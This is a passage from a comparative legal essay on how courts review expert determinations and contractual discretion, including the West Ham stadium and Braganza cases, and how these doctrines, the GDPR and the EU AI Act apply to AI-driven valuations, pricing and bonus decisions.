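The same applies to the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, which corresponds to the macros and settings of 1999. If the parties attached a prompt to their contract, a vendor who adds "value cautiously" has departed from it. Small changes of wording can affect a language model's output, so the vendor cannot assume that even a spelling correction is harmless. If the contract leaves the prompt to the vendor, a bad prompt is poor work rather than a departure from instructions.

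If the parties agreed to accept the model's figure, the accountant who runs the model departs from his mandate by substituting his own, even if his figure is better. This is the reverse of the 1971 mistake with the machinery.

If the parties try to approve a new version during the process, an exchange of emails may not be enough. In *Great Dunmow v Crest Nicholson*, an expert had to value land at a date defined in the contract. According to Wilberforce Chambers' *Great Dunmow Estates Limited v Crest Nicholson Operations Ltd & Ors* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that matters "agreed" during the process had no contractual effect, because the contract barred informal variations and the later agreement did not meet its requirements. A seller who wrote "fine, use the new one" could perhaps still challenge the price. It is safer to include a procedure for updates in the contract from the start,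 such as ten days' notice of any new version and a right for either side to insist on the old one.

### Manifest error is an added exception

Many English contracts make a determination binding "save for manifest error". When a third-party expert makes the determination, this exception widens review, because without it the parties are bound by all the expert's honest mistakes. Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* reports Lord Justice Phillips's explanation in the West Ham case that parties include the exception because they do not want to be held to mistakes. Lawyers nevertheless usually describe such clauses as narrowing the room for dispute, and Hanke (2026), in *Manifesting grounds for challenge*, gives that as their typical purpose. German law applies its test of manifest incorrectness by default, unless the parties exclude it. Saidov notes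 that some Singapore judges also apply the manifest error exception when the contract does not include it.

English courts mainly use two definitions of manifest error. In *Veba*, Lord Justice Simon Brown defined it as "oversights and blunders" so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the determination, that nobody could disagree about them. Mr Justice Lewison later defined it as an error that is "obvious or easily demonstrable without extensive investigation". The Supreme Court approved both definitions in *Sara & Hossein v Blacks* (2023). According to Hanke, the error need not be visible on the face of the decision, and a court may hear sophisticated argument and consider outside evidence.

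These definitions work well enough for arithmetic errors, but they give much less guidance when an expert's interpretation of the contract is probably wrong.

### West Ham and the £18 million option

The Court of Appeal faced that problem in February 2026. CMS's *VAR* gives the background. E20, a public body, holds the head lease of the London Stadium. In March 2013 it granted WH Holding, the owner of West Ham United, a 99-year concession to play football there. The agreement's "anti-embarrassment" clause applied if the club's principal owners or their families sold shares in a "Qualifying Transaction". If the "Adjusted Consideration" reached £125 million, WH Holding owed E20 a rising percentage of the value above that threshold.

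On 11 November 2021 an investor, 1890 Holdings, acquired 27 per cent of WH Holding. The deal had three parts:

- 1890 Holdings bought 187 existing shares for about £25.8 million.
- It paid £18 million for an option to buy another 1,022 shares for £282 million.
- It subscribed £125 million for 688 new shares.

Both sides accepted that the purchase of the 187 shares entitled E20 to about £2.5 million. They disagreed about whether the £18 million option premium should be included in the calculation. If so, WH Holding owed another £3.6 million, a fifth of the premium.

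WH Holding argued that the option was a separate transaction that did not reach the threshold. Local Government Lawyer reports its argument that E20 was due a payment only above a certain price per share, and that the option came to less than half of that price. The £18 million option premium, spread over 1,022 shares, is about £17,600 each, whereas 1890 Holdings paid about £138,000 for each share it bought. E20 replied that the purchase and the option were one deal, so the premium counted.

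The contract sent the dispute to an expert, whose determination "shall (in the absence of manifest error) be final and binding". The expert, senior barrister Terence Mowschenson KC, agreed with E20. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *WH Holding Ltd (claimant/respondent) v London Stadium LLP* (2025) dates his determination to 12 February 2023. The contract protected him from liability for any act or omission, so WH Holding could not sue him. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds expert determination not binding due to manifest errors* explains that WH Holding's only recourse was to prove a manifest error.

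On 27 January 2025 Paul Mitchell KC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, found two manifest errors. The definition of "Consideration" set out three methods of calculation, separated by the word "or". The expert had used one method for the shares and another for the option, then blended the results, which the judge thought had "no basis in the rules". The expert had also been wrong to treat the purchase and the option as a single Qualifying Transaction. According to RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations*, the judge thought the provisions "admirably clear" and regarded the rest as mathematics.

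The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him on 23 February 2026 (2026 EWCA Civ 153). Lord Justice Phillips found the definition of a Qualifying Transaction wide enough to cover the whole deal, since it included any transaction with "the same or substantially similar effect". The word "or" could be read as allowing different methods for different parts of one transaction. The expert could also conclude from the clause's purpose that the parties meant to include all the money the owners received above the threshold. The court accepted that WH Holding's reading had force and might well be correct. But the expert's reading was arguable, so he had made no manifest error, and E20 was entitled to its £3.6 million.

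Phillips restated the test for manifest error. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an error is manifest if, after an investigation limited in time and extent, it is so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the determination, "as to admit of no difference of opinion". An arguable error is not enough, even if the allegation turns out to be well founded.

Ashurst's *Manifest Error in Expert Determination* describes how each side tried to refine this test. E20 argued that "limited investigation" meant a court could do without adversarial argument. The court disagreed, so the parties may have an ordinary hearing. WH Holding argued that a mathematical formula has only one correct answer, so the parties should not be bound by a wrong one unless the formula is truly ambiguous. The court saw no reason to treat formulas differently from other terms.

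Commentators disagree slightly about the order of the analysis. Hanke says a judge should first decide whether the expert made an error and then whether the error was manifest. RPC reads the judgment as allowing these two stages without requiring them. RPC's reading fits the case better, because the court never decided whose interpretation was right. Skipping that question is also sensible, because if the expert's reading is arguable, the challenge fails whatever the answer.

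The threshold is high, but applying it can still be slow. The dispute took three years from the determination to the appeal judgment, and three appeal judges thought a point was open to argument that a High Court judge had thought obvious.

### A price that rose with the company's debts

*Nawaz-Khan v UAP*, decided soon afterwards, had the opposite result. It concerned the sale of a group of companies. Adams explains in *You wait ages for a decision on manifest error* that the price formula added "the amount held by the Company" for potential claims against it and for deferred fee income. The expert took "held" as an accounting term for balances recognised on the balance sheet, and added £350,000 and £158,622 to the price. But these entries were liabilities, and the company had set aside no money to match them, so the buyer would have paid more because of what the company owed.

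The judge called the calculation irrational and arithmetically incorrect, and took both sums off the price. He found a manifest error even though the expert had given "held" a respectable accounting meaning. That reading defeated the purpose of the formula, whereas the strained reading of "or" in the West Ham case survived because it served the evident purpose of the clause.

The buyers had also argued that the expert exceeded his authority, since the formula had only one correct meaning in law. The judge rejected this because interpreting the formula was part of the expert's job, and he did not lose his authority by doing it badly.

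### More grounds than the courts admit

English judges often say that the grounds for challenging an expert's decision are very limited. Saidov thinks this oversimplifies the law. Besides fraud, bias and departure from instructions, he counts unfairness, missing reasons where the contract requires them, and decisions that are unclear, late or in the wrong form. Several of these grounds leave judges broad discretion.

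His most striking example is *John Barker v London Portman Hotel*, where an architect had to grant a builder a "fair and reasonable" extension of time. The court invalidated the extension decision, largely for unfairness, because the architect had made an "impressionistic" assessment instead of calculating logically how each event had delayed the work. He had also misapplied the contract. The court's reasoning comes close to reviewing the substance of the decision. An AI system that produces a plausible number of days without analysing the delays would be open to the same criticism.

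The law is least settled on experts who misread the contract. In an older case about telephone networks, Lord Slynn held that an official who misinterpreted the governing terms had not done what the parties asked of him. On that reasoning, almost any legal mistake takes an expert outside the mandate. *Nawaz-Khan* points the other way, but *GSY v Gladstone* (2025), about a hotel development, gives the older view some support. The expert had found that the parties agreed to cap one side's liability at £800,000. According to HFW's *Expert determination when is a decision enforceable*, he had failed to consider a clause restricting changes to the contract, and the judge treated this as an error of law and a material departure from his instructions. The two recent cases are compatible if an expert who misreads a clause stays within the mandate but one who ignores it does not.

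Saidov wants fewer challenges, so he proposes a presumption that an expert's authority does not depend on reading the contract correctly. Parties could displace the presumption by an express term. He argues persuasively that commercial parties choose an expert for speed and low cost, and that a buyer who loses money through an error of fact is no better off than one who loses it through an error of law. His count of the grounds for challenge is also fair, but most of them concern how the expert went about the task, so a party whose only complaint is that the expert's figure is wrong still has very little to argue.

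### Four faults in a valuation model

The English grounds apply quite differently to common AI faults. In the table, the share sale agreement makes the model's price final. The last column applies only if the agreement also has an exception for manifest error.

| Fault | Departure from the mandate? | Manifest error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method: it calculates a liquidation value when the contract requires a going-concern value | Yes, whatever the effect on the price | Usually |
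| Invented facts: it relies on comparable sales that never took place | Yes if the contract specified the data, otherwise uncertain | Yes, if the sales could obviously have affected the price |
| Misread clause: it leaves a shareholder's loan out of "debt" | Usually not, unless it ignored the clause altogether | Only if nobody could sensibly defend the reading |
| Poor but arguable judgement: it picks a discount rate that most valuers would call too high | No | No |

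Invented facts are the hardest errors to classify. The seller can argue that a model told to work from comparable sales has not done so if the sales are fictional, just as the valuer in *Macro* used the wrong company's assets. The buyer can argue that finding and checking sales was part of the task, so the model did the task, but badly. The seller has the better argument, because whether a sale happened is not a matter of opinion, but she would be much safer with a manifest error clause. She also has to know that the sales are fictional, and she may never find out if the model gives no reasons, as the accountants gave none in *Jones v Sherwood*.

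For the misread clause, the quality of the model's explanation should make little difference. A language model can write a confident defence of almost any interpretation, and the West Ham test depends on whether the interpretation itself is arguable.

Suppose the model sets the price at €3.5 million when the shares are worth €5 million, and a specialist needs six weeks to discover that it counted some debts twice. In English law, an error is manifest only if an investigation limited in time and extent can establish it, so this one may not qualify even though nobody disputes it once it is found. On the better reading of the German test, the length of the search would not matter.

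The parties can write a wider exception. Hanke notes that the contract in *Sara & Hossein* added mathematical error and fraud to manifest error, and that parties can also exclude questions of interpretation from the clause. The seller could ask for an exception covering "manifest error, any arithmetical error and any reliance on a transaction that did not take place". The seller could then reopen the price because of the double-counted debts, however long it took to find them.

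## Rationality review of a party's discretion

If the share sale agreement lets the buyer set the price himself instead of leaving it to an expert, English courts will often imply a term that he must decide rationally, because his own money is at stake. The seller gets more protection than she has against an expert's honest mistakes, but less than in Germany, where a party's price must be fair.

A German court would cut the heating tariff from €118 to €109, the most that costs justified. An English court would probably let the supplier put its own interests first, within limits. Varuhas, in *Three Issues in the Law of Contractual Discretion*, gives "exorbitant" prices, far above a reasonable return, as an example of exceeding those limits, but an extra 8 per cent is hardly exorbitant. The customer would therefore have to show that the supplier ignored something relevant, or that it used a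 power meant for passing on costs for some other purpose.

### An engineer lost at sea

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited* (2015). Renford Braganza, chief engineer on an oil tanker that BP managed, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic in the early hours of 11 May 2009. His contract entitled his widow to death benefits unless, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", his own wilful act, default or misconduct had caused his death.

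BP set up an inquiry team to find out whether it could improve its systems. The team listed six factors that pointed to suicide and concluded that Braganza had most likely jumped. A general manager, Mr Sullivan, received the report, made no inquiries of his own and decided that BP did not have to pay. The trial judge could not determine how Braganza had died.

The Supreme Court found for the widow by three votes to two. Lady Hale, who gave the lead judgment, adopted the *Wednesbury* test, which English courts use to review decisions by public bodies. The first limb concerns the process and requires the decision-maker to have considered the relevant matters and left out the irrelevant ones. The second concerns the outcome, which must not be so unreasonable that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it.

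BP lost because of how it reached its decision. Sullivan had to bear in mind that suicide is inherently improbable and that he needed cogent evidence to find it. The six factors were "straws in the wind", and he should have weighed them against Braganza's normal behaviour shortly before he disappeared, his concern about the weather and his Roman Catholic faith. BP could also have concluded that it was unable to form an opinion. According to Clarkslegal's *Discretionary right in contract*, Mrs Braganza recovered US$230,265 plus interest.

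The two dissenting judges accepted that courts should review such decisions in the same way as administrative ones, but they thought BP had enough evidence.

An insurer could easily repeat Sullivan's mistake with software by buying a fraud score designed to select claims for its staff to check, then refusing every claim above a certain score. Like the BP team's report, the score was made for a different purpose, and a wrongful refusal does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

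### When courts imply the duty

Lady Hale based the duty on the risk of abuse, because the party with the discretion can bind the other and usually has a conflict of interest. In some relationships, such as employment, it is also much more powerful. The duty therefore applies when a party assesses something or chooses among options that affect both sides, but not when it exercises what English lawyers call an absolute right. Travers Smith, a law firm that surveyed ten years of decisions, gives the example of *UBS v Rose* (2018), in which a bank could call in a loan on three months' notice at its "absolute discretion". The court held that the bank did not have to show that its decision was rational.

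A contract's use of the word "discretion" does not by itself make a party's decision subject to rationality review. In *CIT v SpiceJet* (2026), an airline had fallen behind with the rent on two Boeing aircraft. The lessor agreed to take them back on easier terms if the airline paid what it owed. If the airline did not pay, the lessor could "at its discretion" cancel the new agreement and return to the leases. The lessor did so nine months after getting the aircraft back. Mishcon de Reya's *When will a contractual discretion attract a Braganza duty?* (2026) explains that the court implied no duty to use this power rationally, because the lessor could decide for itself how patient to be. Using the power would always hurt the airline, so there were no competing interests to weigh.

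Adding "sole" or "absolute" to a discretion does not remove the duty to use it rationally. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a 2020 case about the trading platform ThinkMarkets, which could void trades at its "absolute discretion" if it suspected market abuse. It had withheld large sums from three customers because it suspected them of using algorithms to exploit delays in its prices. ThinkMarkets accepted that it had to use its power rationally, and the High Court left it to the Financial Ombudsman to decide whether it had. Such wording mainly establishes who decides. HCR Law's *When a lender can't just say 'no'* (2025) points out that a company needs clear language to exclude the duty.

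Two 2025 cases involving lenders differed on whether to imply a duty of rationality. In *Macdonald Hotels v Bank of Scotland*, the bank argued that it had an absolute right to refuse consent under a loan agreement. The court implied the duty anyway, according to Linklaters' *Commercial Court implies duty to act in good faith into consent requirements*, but the bank won because it had pursued its own commercial interests and did not have to balance them against the borrower's. In *Glint Pay v Baker*, a lender had enforced its security by appointing administrators while trying to take over the borrower's business. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the court declined to imply any duty of rationality.

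An employer that uses an AI system to set bonuses will therefore normally owe the duty. A bank probably will not owe it when using such a system to decide when to call in loans, in which case the borrower cannot challenge the decision as irrational, however poor the system is. The scope of the duty may still change. *A Constraint on or Protection from the Exercise of Contractual Discretions?* (Wilken, 2026) describes a continuing debate between two senior judges, Lords Leggatt and Sales.

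### How closely courts look

Varuhas finds that courts enforce the duty, where it applies, with varying strictness. They examine an employer's decision more closely than a decision one bank makes under a contract with another, and they expect more care from a large company with lawyers than from a small voluntary body. They are also more willing to correct a finding of fact than a judgement about someone's merits, because a fact has a right answer and judges are experienced at finding facts. A company that uses an AI system to decide whether a customer committed fraud should expect closer review than a political party that uses one to shortlist candidates.

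In *Braganza*, Illsley (2022) objects that contracting parties need clearer rules than this. He would vary the strictness of review only where a power exists for a specific purpose or is a power to find or evaluate facts. A fraud decision would still get closer review because it falls into the second category.

In large commercial contracts, courts have sometimes refused to review how a party reached its decision. Travers Smith cites a 2016 case about a US$250 million financing between ExxonMobil and the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The court thought it inappropriate to review how ExxonMobil had valued the securities, though Lehman still overturned ExxonMobil's valuation of most of them. In 2019 another judge warned that detailed review would encourage challenges and undermine the speed and certainty that parties to such contracts want.

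The parties can make the decision-making process reviewable by setting a standard for it in their contract. The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement, a standard contract for financial derivatives, requires a party to use "commercially reasonable procedures" when it values terminated trades. A bank that values them with an opaque model must therefore be ready to defend how it used the model as well as the resulting figure.

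### The purpose test in Canada

Canadian courts mainly ask whether a party used its discretion for the purpose the parties intended. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Wastech Services Ltd. v. Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District* (2021). Wastech transported waste for the district, known as Metro, under a long-term contract. Metro could send the waste to any of three disposal sites, and Wastech earned more when the site was farther away. The contract aimed for Wastech's costs to be 89 per cent of its revenue but did not guarantee this in any given year.

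In 2011 Metro sent more waste to a nearer site, and Wastech missed the target. An arbitrator awarded Wastech compensation because Metro had left it no chance of reaching the target. The courts set the award aside. The Supreme Court held that a party exercises a discretion unreasonably if it does so in a way unconnected with the discretion's purposes. Metro had this discretion so that it could operate efficiently and keep costs low, and had used it for that purpose. Three of the nine judges agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning.

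Parties cannot exclude the Canadian duty. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies the Duty to Exercise Contractual Discretion* quotes the court's statement that it applies "irrespective of the intentions of the parties". But its protection is limited because, as Chambers and Partners notes, a decision that serves the right purpose may still deprive the other side of almost everything it hoped to gain from the contract.

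The purpose test suits automated decisions quite well, because somebody has to choose what a system optimises. If Metro had used a routing program set to minimise costs, that setting would have been good evidence of a proper purpose. A setting chosen to deprive Wastech of revenue until it sold its business cheaply would have helped to prove a breach. The test is less useful against carelessness, because a program that is meant to cut costs but miscalculates them still arguably serves a proper purpose.

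### Darts at a dart board

The process limb of the English test is harder to apply to AI systems because a court may be unable to discover which factors went into a system's decision. The Court of Appeal judgment in *Hills v Niksun Inc* (reproduced in Crane, 2016) shows how a court may respond when a human decision-maker does not explain what they considered.

Mr Hills sold security software for Niksun in the UK. His commission on a sale to Credit Suisse's Asia-Pacific business depended on how Niksun divided the credit among its offices. A manager in the United States, Mr Salgame, gave the UK office 48 per cent, although he had assured its manager that it would be "looked after". The trial judge raised the share to two-thirds, which gave Hills another £6,701.75.

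Niksun did not call Salgame as a witness. Lord Justice Vos said the judge could not find the decision rational without knowing what Salgame had actually taken into account. For all the court knew, someone had chosen the figure by "throwing darts at a dart board". The judge was therefore entitled to decide the share himself.

The solicitor Tom Whittaker applied this reasoning to machine learning in *Can Machine Learning and black box systems properly exercise contractual discretion?* (SCL, 2023). Whittaker expects more accurate systems to be harder to explain, so a deployer may have good reason to choose an opaque one. But that reason does not establish which factors determined the system's output in a particular case, and the court may conclude that the deployer in effect decided arbitrarily. Whittaker adds that, unlike in *Quoine*, there may be no single programmer who can explain a machine-learning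 system.

The danger is real, but *Hills* does not always require an employer to show that its decision was reasonable. Vos called that an over-simplification. Hills first had to give grounds for doubting the decision, and Salgame's assurance provided them. Varuhas gives inconsistent treatment as another possible ground. An employee therefore cannot make her employer explain the system just because she is disappointed with her bonus.

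Vos also wanted to know what Niksun had taken into account, which is a much easier question than how millions of numerical weights produced a figure. A deployer can largely answer it by controlling the system's inputs and instructions. If a bonus should depend on sales and client feedback but not on parental leave, the employer can give the system the sales figures and feedback, withhold the leave records and write the two criteria into its instructions.

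This is fairly good evidence that the system did not consider parental leave, although a four-month gap in the sales figures could reveal the leave. It is weaker evidence that the system considered client feedback, because a learned model may receive information and give it no weight. The employer has to show that feedback counted for something, and an explanation written by the model helps only if it is true. The employer does not have to prove that the weight was right, since courts generally leave questions of weight to the decision-maker.

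Controlling the inputs is least useful when nobody expected the important fact. A system with fixed fields for age, rank and medical history would have had no place for Braganza's concern about the weather. An employer that relies on such a system still needs somebody to look for facts outside it.

### A pattern that no human would have found

If a court cannot examine the process, Whittaker expects it to put more emphasis on the outcome. He sees a problem with this, because a system can analyse far more data than a person and may find a sound pattern that no human would have noticed. Its decision could then look like one that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached, only because the court has a human decision-maker in mind.

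This should happen less often than it might seem, because the outcome limb tests the result, not how it was reached. Suppose a system cuts a trader's bonus from £40,000 to £30,000 because the timing of his orders predicts losses two years later. Many managers might have chosen £30,000 for more ordinary reasons, so the result is not outrageous. The employer needs the pattern to defend the result only if the system makes a much larger cut, such as removing the bonus entirely. Varuhas lists reducing a benefit to nil as likely to be unreasonable without good reasons.

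A system's accuracy on past cases may give a rational decision-maker reason to act on its output. If the employer tested the system on ten years of trades and the pattern held, a rational manager could act on the pattern even though he would never have found it himself. Whittaker's own example of a cancer diagnosis supports this, since a patient may reasonably care more about whether the diagnosis is accurate than about how the system reached it.

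However, the employer would have to measure accuracy on the question that matters. Suppose 1 in 100 customers of a trading platform abuses delays in its prices. A system detects 95 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest customers. Among 10,000 customers, it flags 95 abusers and 495 honest customers, so only about 16 per cent of those flagged are abusers. A platform that treated every flag as proof because its system was "95 per cent accurate" would repeat Sullivan's mistake of ignoring how improbable the accusation was at the start. If its contract allows it to act on suspicion, as ThinkMarkets' did, the flag is more useful, because it raises the probability of abuse from 1 to about 16 per cent. Even then, a rational platform would surely look at the account before keeping the customer's money.

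Some decisions cannot be tested against later facts. An employer can check whether predicted losses occurred, but not whether last year's bonuses were "right". For bonuses, accuracy means only that the AI agrees with earlier managers, including their prejudices.

A pattern can also be accurate but irrelevant, like the score that predicted which heating customers would stay. Using that score to exercise a power to pass on costs would fail the Canadian purpose test. It should also breach the English duty, which likewise requires a party to act consistently with the contractual purpose.

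### If both sides agreed to the system

In *Use your discretion*, Whittaker's colleague Engel reports on a panel at London International Disputes Week in 2025, where she asked how these duties would apply to a decision by a "black box" AI system. Christopher Charlton of the law firm Macfarlanes replied that if both parties had agreed to use such a system, a challenge would probably focus on the outcome rather than the decision-making process.

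His view is convincing where two companies have agreed on a particular system and on its inputs. Neither can easily complain afterwards that the method they chose is opaque. Courts already hesitate to examine the process in such contracts, so the agreement would change little.

It is harder to accept when one party runs the system and chooses its data and instructions, because that party still has a conflict of interest. It is harder still when the other party is an employee whose standard contract merely mentions "automated assessment".

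*Braganza* suggests how much a claimant could lose if courts looked only at the outcome. The Court of Appeal and two Supreme Court judges thought BP's conclusion of suicide was reasonable on the evidence, and nobody could prove it wrong. If the contract had left the cause of death to an agreed AI system, and the system had also given suicide as the cause, the widow would probably have received nothing.

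## Reasons, records and the burden of proof

Nobody could prove how Renford Braganza died. When the evidence leaves a judge undecided about a fact that matters, the party with the burden of proof on that fact loses. AI systems are likely to produce many such cases, because the evidence may be in a deleted log or in a model that only its vendor can run.

### A party that sets the term must justify it

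Under section 315 of the German Civil Code, the party that set a term has to show that the term is fair. It must first state the facts that make the term fair, then prove any that the other side disputes. The rail network operator in the BGH's 2011 decision failed to meet the first requirement because it gave no figures.

The operator rightly has this burden because it made the calculation and keeps the books. Train companies that instead sued under competition law often lost because they had to prove their case without seeing those books.

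A supplier with good evidence can justify its price increases in court. In a gas case published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg, the appeal court heard several witnesses, including two outside auditors and the supplier's head of finance and accounting. It concluded that the increases were fair because the supplier's purchase costs had risen and savings elsewhere could not have offset them.

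Suppose the heating supplier says its costs rose by €9 but can prove only €6. The highest fair tariff is then €106, even if the other €3 was real. The supplier need not explain how its AI system set the tariff if invoices and accounts show that it is fair. It has to explain more once the customer has evidence that the switching score influenced the tariff, because the court must then decide whether an irrelevant motive determined her price.

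In English rationality review, the person challenging a decision bears the initial burden. As in *Hills v Niksun*, an employee must give grounds for doubting the decision before a court will draw an adverse inference from the employer's silence.

### A challenger must prove the manifest defect

When a neutral third party made the determination, the challenger has the burden of proof, because both sides promised to accept the result and the challenger wants to be released from that promise. In the dispute over the former bank in Munich, OLG München upheld the new rent because the landlord had not shown that it was manifestly inequitable. The Swiss Bundesgericht also requires the challenger to prove the defect.

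Proof can be expensive. According to the LG München I judgment, the landlord owed the tenant €9,099.81 for half of the agreed expert's bill, so the whole bill was about €18,200. The landlord had also paid for its own valuation, which did not help it.

An AI system can make the challenger's task harder still. A seller may suspect that the buyer ran the valuation model 50 times and submitted the lowest price, but only the buyer knows how many runs there were. German civil procedure partly remedies this. Where the party with the burden of proof cannot know the facts and the opponent can easily supply them, a court may expect the opponent to do so. If the buyer denies the accusation without accounting for his runs, the court can treat it as admitted. This is less useful if only the vendor has the logs, since the vendor is not a party to the lawsuit. The seller should therefore secure a right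 to the logs in the contract.

### Reasoning that even a specialist cannot check

BGH case law also treats an expert determination as manifestly incorrect if its reasoning has such gaps that even a specialist cannot check the result. Otherwise, experts could hide errors by not explaining their results, and a challenger could never prove a manifest error. The challenger has to prove the gap, but not that the result is wrong.

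This rule fills a gap in the definition the BGH used in *Offenbar unrichtiges Schiedsgutachten*. That definition depends on errors that a competent observer would notice, and an observer who sees only a number cannot notice them.

The Munich landlord similarly complained that nobody could follow the expert's adjustments, and that his report did not show whether the comparison rents came from new leases or old ones. OLG München was not persuaded. Although the expert had used his own judgement, the parties could check the result because he had named the properties he used. He had also adjusted for differences in location and fittings, and had tested his figure against a property in Munich's old town.

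A valuation model should not have to justify every adjustment. If it lists eight comparable sales, states how it adjusted each one and shows the resulting range, a specialist can look up the sales and dispute the adjustments. If it returns only "€4.5 million", the specialist can value the company afresh but cannot check how the model reached its figure. Getting the same figure from a second run would not show that the valuation is sound.

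A long report can also fail the test if a specialist can't get from the data to the price. A language model can easily write five pages about a company's customers, staff and order book without giving the numbers that lead to a price of €4.5 million.

The buyer may object that both sides knew the model would give a figure without an explanation and accepted this when they chose it. That is a fair point between two well-advised companies, which could have excluded review altogether. But a court should hesitate to infer from the choice of model alone that the seller accepted this, because she may have assumed that she could ask for the calculation.

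### Bare figures in Switzerland and England

The Bundesgericht came close to the German rule in its 1945 judgment on the accident victim. It remarked that if the three doctors had given only bare figures for the loss of working capacity, nobody could have checked their opinion, and a court could hardly have accepted it as it stood. One commentator had taken the opposite view. The remark did not decide the case, and the word "hardly" leaves room for exceptions. The doctors also gave only brief reasons, which the court accepted.

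Austrian law supports the same conclusion. The OGH asks what an expert who has mastered the material would think of the report, and that test makes sense only if there is material to study.

Under English law, an expert can give a bare figure without reasons, as in *Jones v Sherwood*, so parties who want reasons should ask for them in the contract. If an expert gives inadequate reasons, a court can direct him to state his reasons, according to Clyde & Co's *Setting Aside An Expert Determination* (2014), which cites a 2007 case between the insurers Halifax Life and Equitable Life.

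Reasons can also reveal that an expert misunderstood his mandate. Clyde & Co describe *Shafi v Rutherford* (2014), in which an expert had to value a share in a dental practice. He noticed that the accounts treated certain leases wrongly, but used the accounts anyway because he thought correcting them was outside his instructions. The Court of Appeal held that correcting them was part of his job and ordered a new determination by a different expert. If he had certified only a figure, the disappointed party might never have found out about the leases.

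The English rule therefore gives the vendor of a valuation model a reason to disclose as little as possible. A seller can check a list of comparable sales for any that the model invented, but has nothing specific to challenge if the model returns only a price. An accountant can say that a full report would raise his fee, but a model can produce one for almost nothing. The German rule is better for AI systems, although it works only if the stated reasons are accurate, which experiments can partly test.

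Under English law, an expert's certificate must not be uncertain or qualified, so a model that returns "between €4.2 million and €5.1 million" has probably not determined a price.

### Secret calculations

A supplier that withholds its costs and pricing model as trade secrets has a poor defence under section 315, because a court that receives no figures cannot find the price fair. But the supplier may not have to reveal very much. In the 2008 gas case reproduced by Haufe, the BGH reviewed only the price increase, so the supplier mainly had to show how its costs had changed.

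An outside auditor can also help by reading the purchase contracts and telling the court how much the supplier's costs rose. The customer can then question the auditor without receiving every contract. The auditor's evidence is less convincing when the dispute concerns the pricing model itself, since an auditor who checks invoices may know nothing about the switching score.

German judges can exclude the public from a hearing that deals with important trade secrets, and order the people present to keep them confidential. Since April 2025 they have also been able to classify trade secrets as confidential in ordinary civil cases and limit who sees the documents. At least one person from each side, along with that side's lawyers, must still have access, so the supplier cannot show its model to the judge alone.

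In a dispute over an expert determination, secrecy at first helps the party that likes the result, because the challenger has the burden of proof. In Germany, the uncheckable-reasons test changes this. If the AI vendor refuses to identify its comparable sales, even a specialist may be unable to check the price, and the buyer may lose a favourable price as a result. A buyer who wants a price that will survive a challenge is better off choosing a vendor willing to disclose the calculation to both sides.

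### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Vienna, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

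An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her this information nor adequately explained why it could not. When she tried to have the ruling enforced, another court did not know what the company had to do to comply, so it referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22).

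The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result.

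The word "actually" rules out a general leaflet about how credit scoring works. It should also rule out an explanation a language model writes afterwards, unless the company has some reason to believe the explanation describes how the system reached the decision.

The CJEU rejected the Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. A company that relies on secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. The procedure protects secrets better than a German civil hearing in which both sides see the documents, but it makes the customer depend more on whether the judge understands the system.

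The heating customer could use the right to an explanation to ask which data about her the supplier's system used, and what she would have paid if her switching score had been higher. If the answer is €106 instead of €109, she has the evidence of an irrelevant motive that she needs under section 315.

She may not qualify, however. The right covers automated decisions that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree, and €3 a month may be too little. The Viennese contract was also small, but the operator had refused it. The seller of the engineering company has less to gain from the right, because the GDPR protects information about people and most of the valuation model's data is about a company.

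### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI, imposes further duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing their life or health insurance and making decisions that affect the terms of their employment. A system that sets bonuses is probably covered, but one that values companies or sets heating tariffs generally is not.

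The EU has postponed many of these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. The table shows the effect on the uses in Annex III.

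| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can record events automatically (article 12) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs for a suitable period, normally at least six months (articles 19 and 26) | The provider and the deployer, each for the logs it controls | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected (article 86) | The deployer | 2 August 2026 on its wording |

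The date in the last row is uncertain in practice. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. But article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, which is postponed until December 2027. A deployer can therefore argue that it has nothing to explain before then. An employee could reply that article 86 refers directly to the uses listed in Annex III.

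Article 86 will cover some decisions that the GDPR right does not, because it also applies when a manager decides on the basis of a system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so most price disputes between companies will not qualify.

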